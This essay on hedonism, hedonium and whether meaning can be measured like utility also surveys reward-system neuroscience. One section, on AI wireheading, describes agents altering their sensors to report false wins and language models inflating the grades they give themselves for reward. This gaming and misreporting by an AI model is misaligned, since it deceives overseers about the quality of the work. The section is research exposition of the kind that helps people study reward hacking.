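# Whether maximising human value reduces to maximising pleasure, and whether meaningfulness can be measured like utility

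## The two questions and the words they use

Philosophers of value ask what makes a life go well and what makes one state of the world better than another. According to hedonism, one of the oldest answers, pleasure makes a life good for the person living it, pain makes it bad, and everything else, including friendship and knowledge, matters only for the pleasure or pain it brings. Someone who accepts hedonism and wants the future to hold as much value as possible seems to have reason to fill it with minds in a permanent state of maximal pleasure, whatever else those minds lack.

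A mind could feel intense, unchanging bliss with no memories, no expectations and no knowledge of a world outside itself, and without doing anything. It would not be bored or lonely, because either feeling would spoil the bliss. The first question is whether this is what maximising value amounts to. Many people think something is missing, and they often call it meaning. If they are right, a second question is whether anyone can measure meaning as economists and psychologists try to measure utility.

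Plato used a similar case in *Philebus*. As Heathwood retells it in the encyclopedia article *Hedonism*, Socrates points out that a life of pleasure without knowledge would contain no memory of past pleasures, no anticipation of later ones and no awareness of present ones. He calls it the life of an oyster. Heathwood thinks the hedonist can reply that remembering and looking forward are themselves pleasant, so a life that includes them normally contains more pleasure and is therefore better. But this reply doesn't apply to the blissful mind, because its pleasure is already at the maximum by stipulation, so a hedonist can't say that memory would improve its life.

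### Pleasure, reward, value and meaning

Philosophers use "pleasure" to mean any experience that feels good, which can include solving a problem or helping a friend as well as eating chocolate. They disagree about what these experiences have in common. According to the felt-quality theory, they share one distinctive feeling. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, looked for that feeling in himself and could not find it. Many philosophers since have preferred attitudinal theories, according to which an experience is pleasant because the person having it likes it or wants it.

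The dispute affects whether the blissful mind is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, Heathwood's attitudinal theory counts a sensation as a pleasure only if the person both believes that they are having it and desires to have it. On that theory, a mind with no beliefs could have no pleasure. The felt-quality theory allows such a mind to feel bliss, but it is hard to see why a sensation that the mind neither likes nor wants would be good for it. The simplest fix is to suppose that the mind can think just enough to like its own state. The two questions still apply to this mind, because it knows nothing else and does nothing.

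Reward is a signal in a brain or a learning machine that strengthens the preceding behaviour. Rewards often come with pleasure, but the definition doesn't require them to feel like anything.

Something has instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about, as medicine is, and intrinsic value if it is good in itself, as health or pleasure might be. What is good *for* someone, which philosophers call well-being or welfare, also differs from what is simply good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting.

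This second distinction splits the question about maximising value in two. The philosopher W. D. Ross compared two imaginary worlds with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the second the reverse. Ross thought that very few people would hesitate to call the first world better. If it is better, hedonism could be true about well-being and false about the value of a world. Someone could grant that the blissful mind has the best possible life for itself and still deny that a universe of such minds is the best possible universe. To show that only pleasure makes a world better, a hedonist also needs welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value.

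Meaningfulness is the value a life has because of its point, purpose or significance, regardless of how the person feels about it. Felt meaning is a person's sense that their life, or something in it, is meaningful. People use "meaning" loosely in everyday talk, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* groups its uses under making sense, having a purpose and mattering. Philosophers also distinguish the meaning *of* life, usually some purpose of the whole cosmos, from meaning *in* a particular life, which a person might have even if the cosmos has no purpose. The complaint about the blissful mind seems to be about meaning in a life.

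A small change to the case shows why felt meaning needs its own name. Suppose the mind's designers add to its bliss a constant sense that everything matters enormously. The mind now has as much felt meaning as possible, but it still has no purpose and matters to nobody. Most people who thought something was missing would presumably still think so. If so, even a perfect measure of felt meaning would leave out what they think is missing.

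### What moves people and what is good for them

Jeremy Bentham combined two claims in the opening lines of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He wrote that pain and pleasure, mankind's "two sovereign masters", determine both what people will do and what they ought to do. The first claim is psychological hedonism. In its usual modern form, it holds that people desire only their own pleasure, or relief from pain, for its own sake. Hedonism about well-being is a claim about what is good for people, and it neither entails psychological hedonism nor follows from it.

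Even if people want nothing but pleasure, knowledge or friendship might still be good for them, as vegetables are good for a child who wants only sweets. The inference from psychological hedonism to hedonism about well-being needs another premise, that only what a person desires for its own sake is good for that person. Heathwood points out that this premise is itself a rival theory of well-being, on which things are good for people because they desire them. A hedonist who relies on it is no longer treating hedonism as the basic account of well-being.

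Even if only pleasure is good for people, they might still want other things. A hedonist would say that a father who makes himself miserable to give his child a good start is acting against his own good, but can accept that such a father exists. Hedonists have even advised people to want other things. John Stuart Mill, Bentham's successor among the utilitarians, observed that some people enjoy their lives most when enjoyment isn't their aim.

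Psychological hedonism also looks doubtful in its own right. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, listed desires for esteem, for being loved and for knowledge, and David Hume added hunger, vengeance and the wish for another person's happiness. None of these has one's own pleasure as its object. Defenders answer that all such desires are derivative, and that people want esteem only because they expect to enjoy it. One can explain almost any choice this way, even by saying that a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades does it for a moment of satisfaction. But if someone would take pleasure in an outcome, it doesn't follow that they wanted it as a means to the pleasure, and the explanation fits very badly with desires about what happens after one's death.

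The difference between the two claims affects how to interpret evidence about choice. If people refuse a life of unbroken bliss, their refusal counts against psychological hedonism, but they may still be refusing what is best for them. If an animal or a person pursues a stimulus to the exclusion of everything else, that doesn't show that the stimulus is good for them.

### Three accounts of well-being

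Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, divided theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. This division has become standard.

Bentham's hedonism is the simplest version of the first kind. In the chapter on motives in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he called pleasure "the only good", leaving aside immunity from pain, and pain the only evil. How much a pleasure is worth in itself depends only on its intensity and duration. Its source makes no difference, so push-pin, a trivial game, is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. By this standard, the blissful mind has about as good a life as there could be.

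A faint pleasure can add up to more than a strong one if it lasts long enough. If a human life of eighty years contains a hundred units of pleasure a year, and an oyster's life contains one unit a year, the oyster's total will match the human's after 8,000 years and exceed it from then on. The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who was not a hedonist, considered a similar case and accepted that the oyster-like life is better. Many people say they would choose the human life over an oyster's life of any length. As Heathwood notes, their objection applies to more than hedonism. Any theory that gives some value to simple pleasure will let a long enough oyster life outweigh everything else, unless some goods outrank any amount of that pleasure.

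The historian Thomas Carlyle had mocked utilitarianism as a philosophy for swine, and Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He held that the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling are higher, and worth more than bodily pleasures of the same intensity and length. His test was the preference of competent judges, people who have experienced both kinds. He therefore wrote that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied". On one reading, no quantity of a lower pleasure equals a higher one, so the blissful mind, which has only sensation, falls short of a good human life however long it lasts.

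This move is hard to reconcile with hedonism. If two pleasures match in intensity and duration and one is still worth more, then something besides the amount of pleasantness is adding value. Mill spoke of nobility, and G. E. Moore and later critics concluded that he had stopped being a hedonist. A defender can answer that nobility counts only because it makes a pleasure more pleasant, but it is hard to see how it would do that. Mill seems to avoid Bentham's verdict on the blissful mind only by counting something other than pleasantness, which hedonism was supposed to exclude.

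On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Part of their appeal comes from cases like Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user any experience they would like. Someone who wants to write a great novel wants to actually write it, but the machine would give them only the impression that they had. Parfit describes a position between hedonism and desire theories, called preference-hedonism, which counts only preferences about one's own experience. Near the end of his life, Freud refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On preference-hedonism, thinking in torment was better for him, even though euphoria would have been more pleasant.

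Under desire theories, how good the blissful mind's life is depends on what it wants. If it wants nothing, its life is neither good nor bad for it. If it wants only for the bliss to continue, that desire is fulfilled at every moment, and a theory that adds up fulfilled desires implies that its life is superb. Parfit thought that adding up desires this way was a mistake. He imagined someone offering to inject you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you would always have a supply. The sum of your fulfilled desires would rise enormously, but your life would be no better.

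He therefore preferred theories based on global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. On these theories, becoming a blissful mind would be bad for a person who would reject that future on a full view of both lives, and good for a person who would embrace it. The theories help much less with minds built from scratch, since such minds never form a view of their lives as a whole.

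Desire theories also have trouble with strange preferences. John Rawls imagined a man who, knowing all the facts, most wants to count blades of grass. One can reply that he fails to appreciate what he is missing. James Griffin argues in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998) that this reply makes value depend less on the desire itself and more on the nature of the thing desired.

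That thought leads to objective list theories, on which certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. If pleasure is on the list, the blissful mind has plenty of one good and none of the others. An attraction of the view is that it gives a straightforward explanation of the sense that something is missing.

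It also faces the objection that someone could have everything on the list and be unmoved by all of it. Few would say that this person is doing well. Hybrid theories respond by counting knowledge or friendship as a benefit only when the person enjoys it or wants it. But they make it unclear what the blissful mind lacks *for itself*, since it would neither enjoy nor want anything outside its bliss. A defender of bliss could add that a theory made for humans needn't apply to such a different creature. Most philosophers assume that one account of well-being covers every being whose life can go well or badly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though some have proposed one theory for humans and another for other animals.

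### How "utility" changed its meaning

In plain English, "utility" means usefulness. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, describes how the word's meaning changed. Bentham narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, which he treated as the same thing. W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s. Economists then began to use "utility" for the good that an object produces, so that a person's utility meant that person's good. Later they also gave it a technical sense, a number that represents preference.

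Economists moved from pleasure to preference because they could observe people's choices, but doubted that anyone could measure pleasure and pain inside people's heads or compare them between people. In the modern sense, option A has more utility for a person than option B if and only if the person prefers A. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 5 and 0. Someone who chooses according to consistent preferences therefore maximises utility by definition, but we can't infer from this how the tea feels to drink or whether it does them any good.

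In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) gave the two senses separate names. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain in an experience, as in Bentham. Decision utility, for which "preference utility" is a clearer name, is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. They illustrate the difference with a patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters again. The toasters then have equal preference utility for him but different experienced utility.

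People with ordinary memories show a milder version of the same split. Redelmeier and Kahneman studied 682 colonoscopy patients and left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came just before. The half given the extra minute remembered the whole procedure more favourably than the others did, although they had endured more discomfort. Since people generally choose to repeat whichever episode they remember as better, their choices can be a poor guide to how much pleasure or pain they will feel.

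Mixing the senses has also caused errors in theory. Broome's example in *Lessons from economics* is the economist John Harsanyi, who took a utility scale developed for choices between gambles and treated its numbers as measuring how much things matter to a person's well-being. If they do measure this, an hour of something good for certain must be exactly as good for you as an even chance of two hours or none. But the certain hour may well be better, and the definition of a word can't settle whether it is. Kenneth Arrow had warned in 1951 that the scale "has nothing to do with welfare considerations". Broome allows that Harsanyi had a better argument available but chose not to use it.

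The blissful mind has the highest possible experienced utility, but it never chooses anything, so an economist could not infer its preference utility. The proposal to measure meaningfulness like utility is ambiguous between these two senses of utility. It could mean measuring the strength of a feeling, as the colonoscopy researchers did when they asked patients to rate their discomfort every minute. It could also mean finding numbers that match what people would choose when meaning is at stake. Meaningfulness is a value that a life has regardless of how the person feels about it, so either kind of scale would need a further argument to connect it with meaningfulness.

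## How maximising value could end in maximal pleasure

A short argument leads to the blissful mind, from premises that many people would accept if they met them one at a time:

1. The value of an outcome is the pleasure in it minus the pain, or always rises and falls with that amount.
2. How much pleasure a mind feels depends on its physical state.
3. With advanced enough technology, someone could produce pleasure directly, and get more of it from the same resources than people get by living ordinary lives.
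4. Someone who maximises value with limited resources puts them wherever they yield the most value.

Someone who maximises value would therefore produce pleasure directly, and would support ordinary lives only as far as they helped produce more pleasure.

The claim that value is pleasure is about what makes outcomes good, so it goes further than hedonism about well-being, which is only about what is good for people. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette supports it by arguing that when we feel pleasure, we are directly acquainted with its goodness. That may be right, but most of hedonism's opponents can agree. Pummer (2017) points out that most pluralists, who think that several kinds of thing are good for people, count pleasure as one of them. Feeling that pleasure is good can't show that other things, such as knowledge, aren't good too. Rawlette's case for hedonism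 therefore depends on her more contentious argument that pleasure and goodness are conceptually connected.

Many people who don't think that value *is* pleasure still think that pleasure is a good guide to it. But pleasure might be a good guide to how well people's lives are going only because friendship, success and health usually cause it. If so, it would stop being a guide once someone produced it without those causes, just as holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. The weaker version of the premise therefore has to say that pleasure is *always* a good guide to value, not just that the two are correlated in ordinary lives.

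The link would have to hold even for pleasure produced in a completely new way, and it is hard to see why anyone but a hedonist would expect that.

The claim that pleasure depends on physical states is much less controversial, though it doesn't settle whether anything far simpler than a brain could have the right states. The claim about how many resources pleasure requires is empirical, and nobody has tested it. It is plausible because a human life uses most of its resources on things other than pleasure, such as sleeping, commuting and keeping a body warm. But pleasure might turn out to need memory, a body and other people. In that case, giving people good lives might be the most efficient way to produce it, and the argument would support doing so. Anyone relieved by this possibility should probably reject the claim that value is pleasure, since their relief suggests that they wanted the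 good lives for more than the pleasure in them.

Someone can also accept the argument's claims about value and the resources needed to produce it, but refuse to maximise. J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams, separates judging outcomes from judging actions. Someone like Ross could agree that an action has the better consequences but still think it wrong because it breaks a promise. They might also think that blissful minds are the best use of an empty galaxy, but deny that anyone may turn living people into such minds. The argument is therefore much stronger as a claim about which future would be best than as advice about what to do to people who already exist.

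### From the electrode operator to happiness machines

Smart's own version of the argument started from an experiment on rats. In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the animals switch on the current with a lever. Some pressed it every few seconds for hours. This doesn't by itself show that the stimulation felt good, but Smart assumed it did. He imagined a man with several electrodes in his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking.

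An obvious objection is that such a man would neglect everything else or wear out his capacity for pleasure. Utilitarians have long used a similar argument to defend poetry against push-pin, saying that the pleasures of poetry are more fecund, Bentham's word for pleasures that lead to further pleasures. Smart removed the objection by imagining an electrode operator who does a full day's work, spends a few contented hours at the switch each evening and suffers no ill effects. He then supposed that medicine, engineering and farming improve until most people can spend most of their time this way. Smart asked whether this would be the society we have been striving for, and wrote, "Surely the pure hedonist would have to say that it was."

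Smart himself was reluctant to call the operator happy. He was sure the operator would be contented and enjoying himself, but he thought that calling someone happy also expresses approval of their state. We would be contented once we became operators, but we aren't contented with the prospect now. The opposite is true of a man hurrying to catch a bus to the dentist, who wants to catch it now but will wish he had missed it once the drill starts. Smart also held that ultimate ethical principles express attitudes, so he concluded that two utilitarians who disagreed about the operator would differ only in their ultimate attitudes. Someone who thinks there are facts about value must also consider whether our present dislike of the prospect is a mistake.

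Smart saw that the argument also bears on who should exist. If a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, there should be far more sheep and far fewer humans, with just enough people to look after the flocks. By the same reasoning, a contented fish is as good as the sheep, and a contented beetle as good as the fish. Smart found this hard to accept, and suspected that many of his readers, like him, preferred complex and intellectual pleasures for their own sake.

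In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other.

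They could both have been right, since Stock was predicting what people would enjoy and Yudkowsky was describing what he valued. Yudkowsky's refusal alone doesn't refute hedonism, but he also argued that even if everything we value makes us happy, we may value it for itself as well. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result we care about. Yudkowsky didn't value discoveries or beauty without anyone to enjoy them, so a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room was worth nothing to him. He thought a discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and someone takes joy in it.

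Smart's operator and Stock's scientist are still people with bodies and jobs. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considered hardware that could run something like an animal's nervous system on much less energy, and asked how much pleasure a designer could get from each joule. He introduced the word "hedonium" for the hardware that produces pleasure most efficiently, and "dolorium" for the equivalent for pain. "Utilitronium" sometimes means the same as hedonium, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hedonium*, it can also mean matter arranged to produce whatever a utilitarian values, such as satisfied preferences.

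Shulman's default guess was that the best hardware would produce as many units of pleasure per joule as units of pain. Knutsson (2017) objects that it is unclear what these units are. If someone asked whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, we would first need to know what one unit of each is. Some theorists propose the just noticeable difference as the unit, meaning the smallest change in pleasure that a subject can detect. A designer could then build something that registers a vast number of tiny steps, and we might not recognise it as feeling more pleasure than a human does. Knutsson's objection doesn't show that hedonium is impossible, but it does apply to the argument, because comparing the yield of hedonium with that of a human life requires amounts of pleasure that add up, and no account of such amounts is generally accepted.

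Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), use the same kind of case to show how much the value of a future depends on the theory of well-being. Hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education benefit people according to all three. The implications would be very different for a civilisation that could design minds from scratch. It might fill the future with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective list theory, this future could lose almost everything of value. But if only experience matters, a future full of friendship, art and achievement wastes resources that could have run happiness machines.

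If happiness machines yield a thousand times as much pleasure as human lives from the same resources, a hedonist would give a universe of flourishing humans a thousandth of the value of a universe of machines. Filling the future with good human lives is therefore not a safe default. Someone who can't decide between the theories might divide the resources equally. If value is proportional to resources, this would secure about half of the possible value whichever theory is right.

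### Why it isn't enough to value several goods

The usual way to resist the argument is to say that pleasure is one good among several. Whether this helps depends on how the goods combine. Suppose a designer has a budget of 12. A unit of pleasure, p, costs 1, and a unit of some other good, k, costs 2. Let k be knowledge. These are some of the ways to spend the whole budget:

| Pleasure (p) | Knowledge (k) | p + k | p × k |
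|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If value is p + k, each unit of the budget produces one unit of value as pleasure but only half a unit as knowledge. The designer therefore spends the whole budget on pleasure, even though they value knowledge for its own sake. If knowledge counts three times as much, so that value is p + 3k, the designer spends everything on knowledge and leaves no pleasure. When goods simply add up and each gives a constant return, the best plan is to spend everything on the good with the highest return.

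If value is p × k, the best plan is to spend half the budget on each, which gives 6 units of pleasure, 3 of knowledge and a value of 18. Twelve units of pleasure without any knowledge now have a value of 0. Yudkowsky's view of discovery has roughly this form, since he thinks neither the joy nor the discovery has full value without the other.

Smart used similar algebra to compare Mill and Moore. He suggested that for Mill, pleasantness works like x in x × y × z, where y and z stand for other qualities of an experience, so an experience without pleasure has no value. For Moore, it works more like x in (x + 1) × y × z, so an experience without pleasure can still have some value. If we use (p + 1) × k as the formula in the example above, the best plan is 5.5 units of pleasure and 3.25 of knowledge. Pure knowledge then has some value, but pure pleasure still has none.

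A mixture can also be best when goods are added rather than multiplied, if each has diminishing returns, so that the tenth unit of pleasure adds less value than the first. If value is √p + √k, the best plan is 8 units of pleasure and 2 of knowledge, which gives about 4.24, compared with 3.46 for pleasure alone. However, if returns diminish only within each mind, a designer can partly avoid the effect by making more minds.

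These sums don't show how goods really combine. Multiplying goods to rule out the happiness machines also has an uncomfortable consequence, because we should then expect most futures to be far worse than the best one, even if they do fairly well in most respects. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but with five factors the average product is only about 0.03, and only about one future in a thousand scores above 0.48.

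Multiplying also doesn't make human lives the best way to maximise value. A designer who needs some knowledge in every mind will look for the knowledge that takes the fewest resources and still counts, which might be the multiplication tables. A universe of contented minds that know their multiplication tables would satisfy the formula, but I doubt many people who find meaning missing from hedonium would be happy with it.

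 To exclude such a future, a pluralist has to explain which knowledge matters and why.

Hedonism is not the only view that leads to this repetition. If each region of space and time contributes its value independently, some arrangement of matter yields the most value for the resources it uses, and a maximiser makes as many copies of it as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement might be as large as a planet with a long history, or as small as a moment of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A pluralist who adds up value in this way would also fill the universe with copies, perhaps of the most resource-efficient friendship.

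### Why the most pleasure need not be the most intense

The blissful mind feels the most intense pleasure possible, but a maximising hedonist seeks the most total pleasure. As Knutsson points out, that might come from many instances of weaker pleasure.

Suppose that running a mind with pleasure w takes F + w² units of resource. F is the fixed amount needed to run a mind at all, and the squared term means that each further step in intensity takes more resources than the last. Pleasure per unit of resource is then w / (F + w²). This rises while w² is less than F and falls once w² is greater, so it peaks at w = √F.

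If F is 4, the best intensity is 2, and each mind uses 8 units of resources. A budget of 1,040 units supports 130 of these minds, with a total pleasure of 260. The same budget supports only 10 minds with an intensity of 10, and their total pleasure is 100.

If designers reduce the resources each mind needs, cutting F to 0.01, the best intensity falls to 0.1. The maximiser then produces enormous numbers of minds that feel only faint pleasure, which is much closer to Smart's beetles than to permanent ecstasy.

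The formula is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many resources pleasure would require. If the requirement were F + w, more intense pleasure would always give a better return, and the maximiser would choose the most intense pleasure available. Trammell (2019) argues in *The potatium shockwave* that resource requirements probably do rise in the way that favours weaker pleasure. Robots spreading through space would then create many mediocre experiences rather than fully optimise each planet for pleasure. He makes an exception if time is limited, because spreading further then brings diminishing returns and optimising each planet more thoroughly becomes worthwhile.

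The answer also depends on population ethics, the study of how to value populations of different sizes. The calculation so far uses the total view, which counts all well-being equally. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only so far as its well-being exceeds some positive level. If that level is 1.5 and F is 4, the best intensity is the w that maximises (w − 1.5) / (4 + w²), and it rises from 2 to 4. So even someone who is certain that only pleasure is good needs to settle questions about costs and population ethics before knowing whether to make the blissful mind.

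### The case for hedonium

Few people who picture a universe of hedonium want it. Its defenders can reply that people are bad at picturing it. Some of them call the mistake value conflation. People judge an outcome by a sign that has always accompanied value, even when that sign is no longer reliable. A cook who has always measured coarse salt by the spoon makes the same kind of mistake when she adds as many spoonfuls of fine salt and the soup comes out too salty.

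Variety is the best example. Compare ten minutes of one piece of music with five minutes each of two pieces, where every minute is equally pleasant. Many people would prefer the second programme, but they may be imagining that the change brings extra pleasure, in which case the programmes wouldn't be equally pleasant. If people avoid counting that pleasure twice, the defenders say, they should find the programmes equally good, and should also prefer a lifetime of staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss to an ordinary happy life. Our attachment to human beings might be a similar mistake if what we really care about is the capacity to feel.

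Smart used this kind of explanation for a harder case. He imagined a universe with a single inhabitant, who falsely believes that other beings are in torment and delights in the thought. Smart thought this universe was better than an empty one, because the sadist is happy and can't hurt anybody. He thought we feel revulsion because sadists in our own world do harm, just as we would find cheese itself distasteful if we had got an electric shock whenever we tasted it as children.

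People surely do make mistakes like these, as many do when they imagine that a blissful mind would be bored. But the same explanation can count against hedonism. Friendship, discovery and success usually bring pleasure, so someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might be mistaking a sign of value for the value itself. We can't tell whether hedonists or their opponents are making the mistake unless we already know what is valuable.

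The defence can also seem stronger than it is because "happiness" can mean either pleasure or the moments people would most like to live again. It sounds absurd not to want a universe full of such moments, but they may not be the most pleasant ones. Someone might most want to relive a painful last conversation with a parent. Ranking moments by preference also gives no total for a life or a universe, and people who most want to relive one moment may not want a life that consists of nothing else.

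Some defenders go further and argue that experiences can't affect one another's value. If one outcome is better than another, some difference between them must make it better. Suppose a complete list of experiences describes everything about an outcome. Then only a difference in experiences can make one outcome better than another, and the defenders conclude that an outcome's value is the sum of the values of its experiences.

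This conclusion doesn't follow. A complete list of the experiences in a life, with their times, also determines their order, how varied they are and how often each one occurs. These are facts about the whole, and someone can value them without adding anything to the list. Suppose a life consists of three experiences, each worth 5 on its own, and each distinct kind of experience adds 3. Three experiences of the same kind are then worth 18, and three of different kinds are worth 24, although the parts sum to 15 in both cases. Order can matter too. A life with pleasures of 2, 5 and then 8 has the same sum as one with 8, 5 and then 2, but many people would prefer the life that gets better.

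A defender can insist that order and variety matter only when someone notices and enjoys them. That may be true, but it assumes the hedonist's view, which the argument from complete lists was supposed to support. Whether variety matters in itself is important for hedonium, which consists of the same experience repeated. If a second copy of an experience adds less value than the first, a universe of copies could lack most of the value its makers hoped for.

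In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), the philosopher David Pearce, who campaigns for using biotechnology to end suffering, contrasts uniform bliss with what he calls gradients of intelligent bliss, which he thinks people would welcome. People would still have better and worse moments, but even the worse ones would be better than anything humans feel now. He suggests that utilitronium appeals to almost no one, partly because people expect to lose their identity in it. But raising someone's general mood seems to preserve most of their memories, values and preferences.

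Pearce also gives a practical reason for gradients. An intelligent being has to respond differently to good and bad news, which it can't do if everything feels equally rewarding. A civilisation in uniform bliss therefore couldn't look after itself, whereas one with gradients could last indefinitely. In a later interview with Ludwig Raal, he still favours gradients and doubts that any classical digital computer could have a unified conscious mind. If he is right about computers, some designs for hedonium would produce no pleasure.

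People who live with gradients of bliss can still learn, plan and love, which answers much of the complaint about the blissful mind. But if that is the reason for keeping gradients, they have only instrumental value. A mind whose pleasure moves between 90 and 100 gets less pleasure than one that stays at 100, so a hedonist who wants to maximise pleasure would want gradients only in minds that have work to do. Those minds could look after a universe of otherwise uniform bliss, much as Smart's last humans looked after the sheep. Pearce suggests a compromise in which utilitronium fills the universe outside a small region where people live with gradients. He thinks most objectors wouldn't mind, just as most people today wouldn't care if someone turned a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium. Their indifference might make the compromise possible in practice, but it doesn't show that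 the utilitronium would be valuable.

### Maximising a signal and valuing the world

Smart's operator is after a feeling of his own, whereas Yudkowsky wants real discoveries. AI researchers have drawn a similar contrast between two kinds of machine. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, an early theoretical treatment, define both by the score that the machine gives to each possible action a:

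- A reward-maximising agent scores a by the sum, over states s and rewards r, of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r.
- A state-valuing agent scores a by the sum, over states s, of B(s | a) × u(s).

Here B(s | a) is the agent's estimate of the probability that action a leads to state s of the world, and B(r | s) is the probability of then observing reward r. The function u gives each state a value. Only the first formula includes the observed reward.

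Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Suppose it estimates that it will win 60% of its games. A reward-maximising agent scores honest play at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it can alter its sensors to always report a win, it scores doing so at 1, so it alters them. A state-valuing agent, whose function u refers to the board, scores a lost game at −1 whatever the sensors show. Everitt and Hutter connect this with Nozick's experience machine, which a reward-maximising agent would enter and a state-valuing agent would not. In their small simulation, with 20 possible states, the reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which a false signal reported the highest reward.

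Similar behaviour has since appeared in language models. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive and on summarising news. In one condition, each model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. On summaries, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured against reference summaries, was only about 0.05. When the reward was based on this accuracy measure instead, both figures were about 0.20.

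The models also inflated their grades when grading themselves had no effect on the reward, so control over the reward doesn't explain all of the inflation. In that condition, their grades for summaries exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Mistral also kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. This makes sense because a model that always gives itself full marks gets the same reward for right and wrong answers, so it has no incentive to get worse.

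Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best policy whenever it always yields the full reward of 1 and honest work yields less on average. The proof and the experiment support the idea that optimisation favours the easier route to a high score. They don't show that a high score is valuable or that the model feels anything when it gets one. Both models were also small and had a very simple way to cheat.

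Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, goes further and likens a reinforcement learning agent, a machine that learns by pursuing reward, to a hedonistic act utilitarian. Both choose the action they expect to produce the most of something, which in Roff's account is reward for the machine and pleasure for the utilitarian. But a reward signal need not feel good. In maximising only its own reward, the machine is also more like an egoist than a utilitarian, who counts everyone's pleasure.

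Valuing states of the world doesn't by itself rule out tampering. Everitt and Hutter show that a designer can choose a function u that assigns value to the observed reward, and an agent with this function would also alter its sensors. Whether the agent tampers therefore depends on which features of the world its function values. A hedonistic utilitarian already values a state of the world, the amount of pleasure in it. She would refuse a pill that merely convinced her that everyone was happy, because it would leave their actual pleasure unchanged. But she would build hedonium if it really does produce the most pleasure from the resources available.

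## What stimulating the brain's reward system does

Making hedonium would require knowing which physical states feel good. Smart's example of the electrode operator assumes that pleasure comes from stimulating the reward system, the network of brain areas that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Smart took it for granted that the rats pressing Olds and Milner's lever enjoyed the current. The rats couldn't report what they felt, but patients with electrodes in their brains could, and since the 1980s researchers have also been able to measure an animal's pleasure separately from how hard it works for a reward.

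### Rats that worked for a current

Olds and Milner found the effect by accident while looking for the brain areas that control sleep. In the experiment they published in 1954, described in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat could press the lever for current for three hours before they disconnected it for thirty minutes. They measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, pressed in 75% to 92% of intervals while the lever worked and 6% to 21% once it didn't. Olds and Milner called their control over these rats "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used".

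How often rats pressed a pedal for current depended on where the electrode was. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that rats pressed a pedal that delivered no current about five times an hour or less once they were used to the box. They pressed about 200 times an hour with an electrode at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 times at the back of the hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 times at one site in the midbrain. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats sought the current at 36 sites, avoided it at 11, and were indifferent to it at the other 29.

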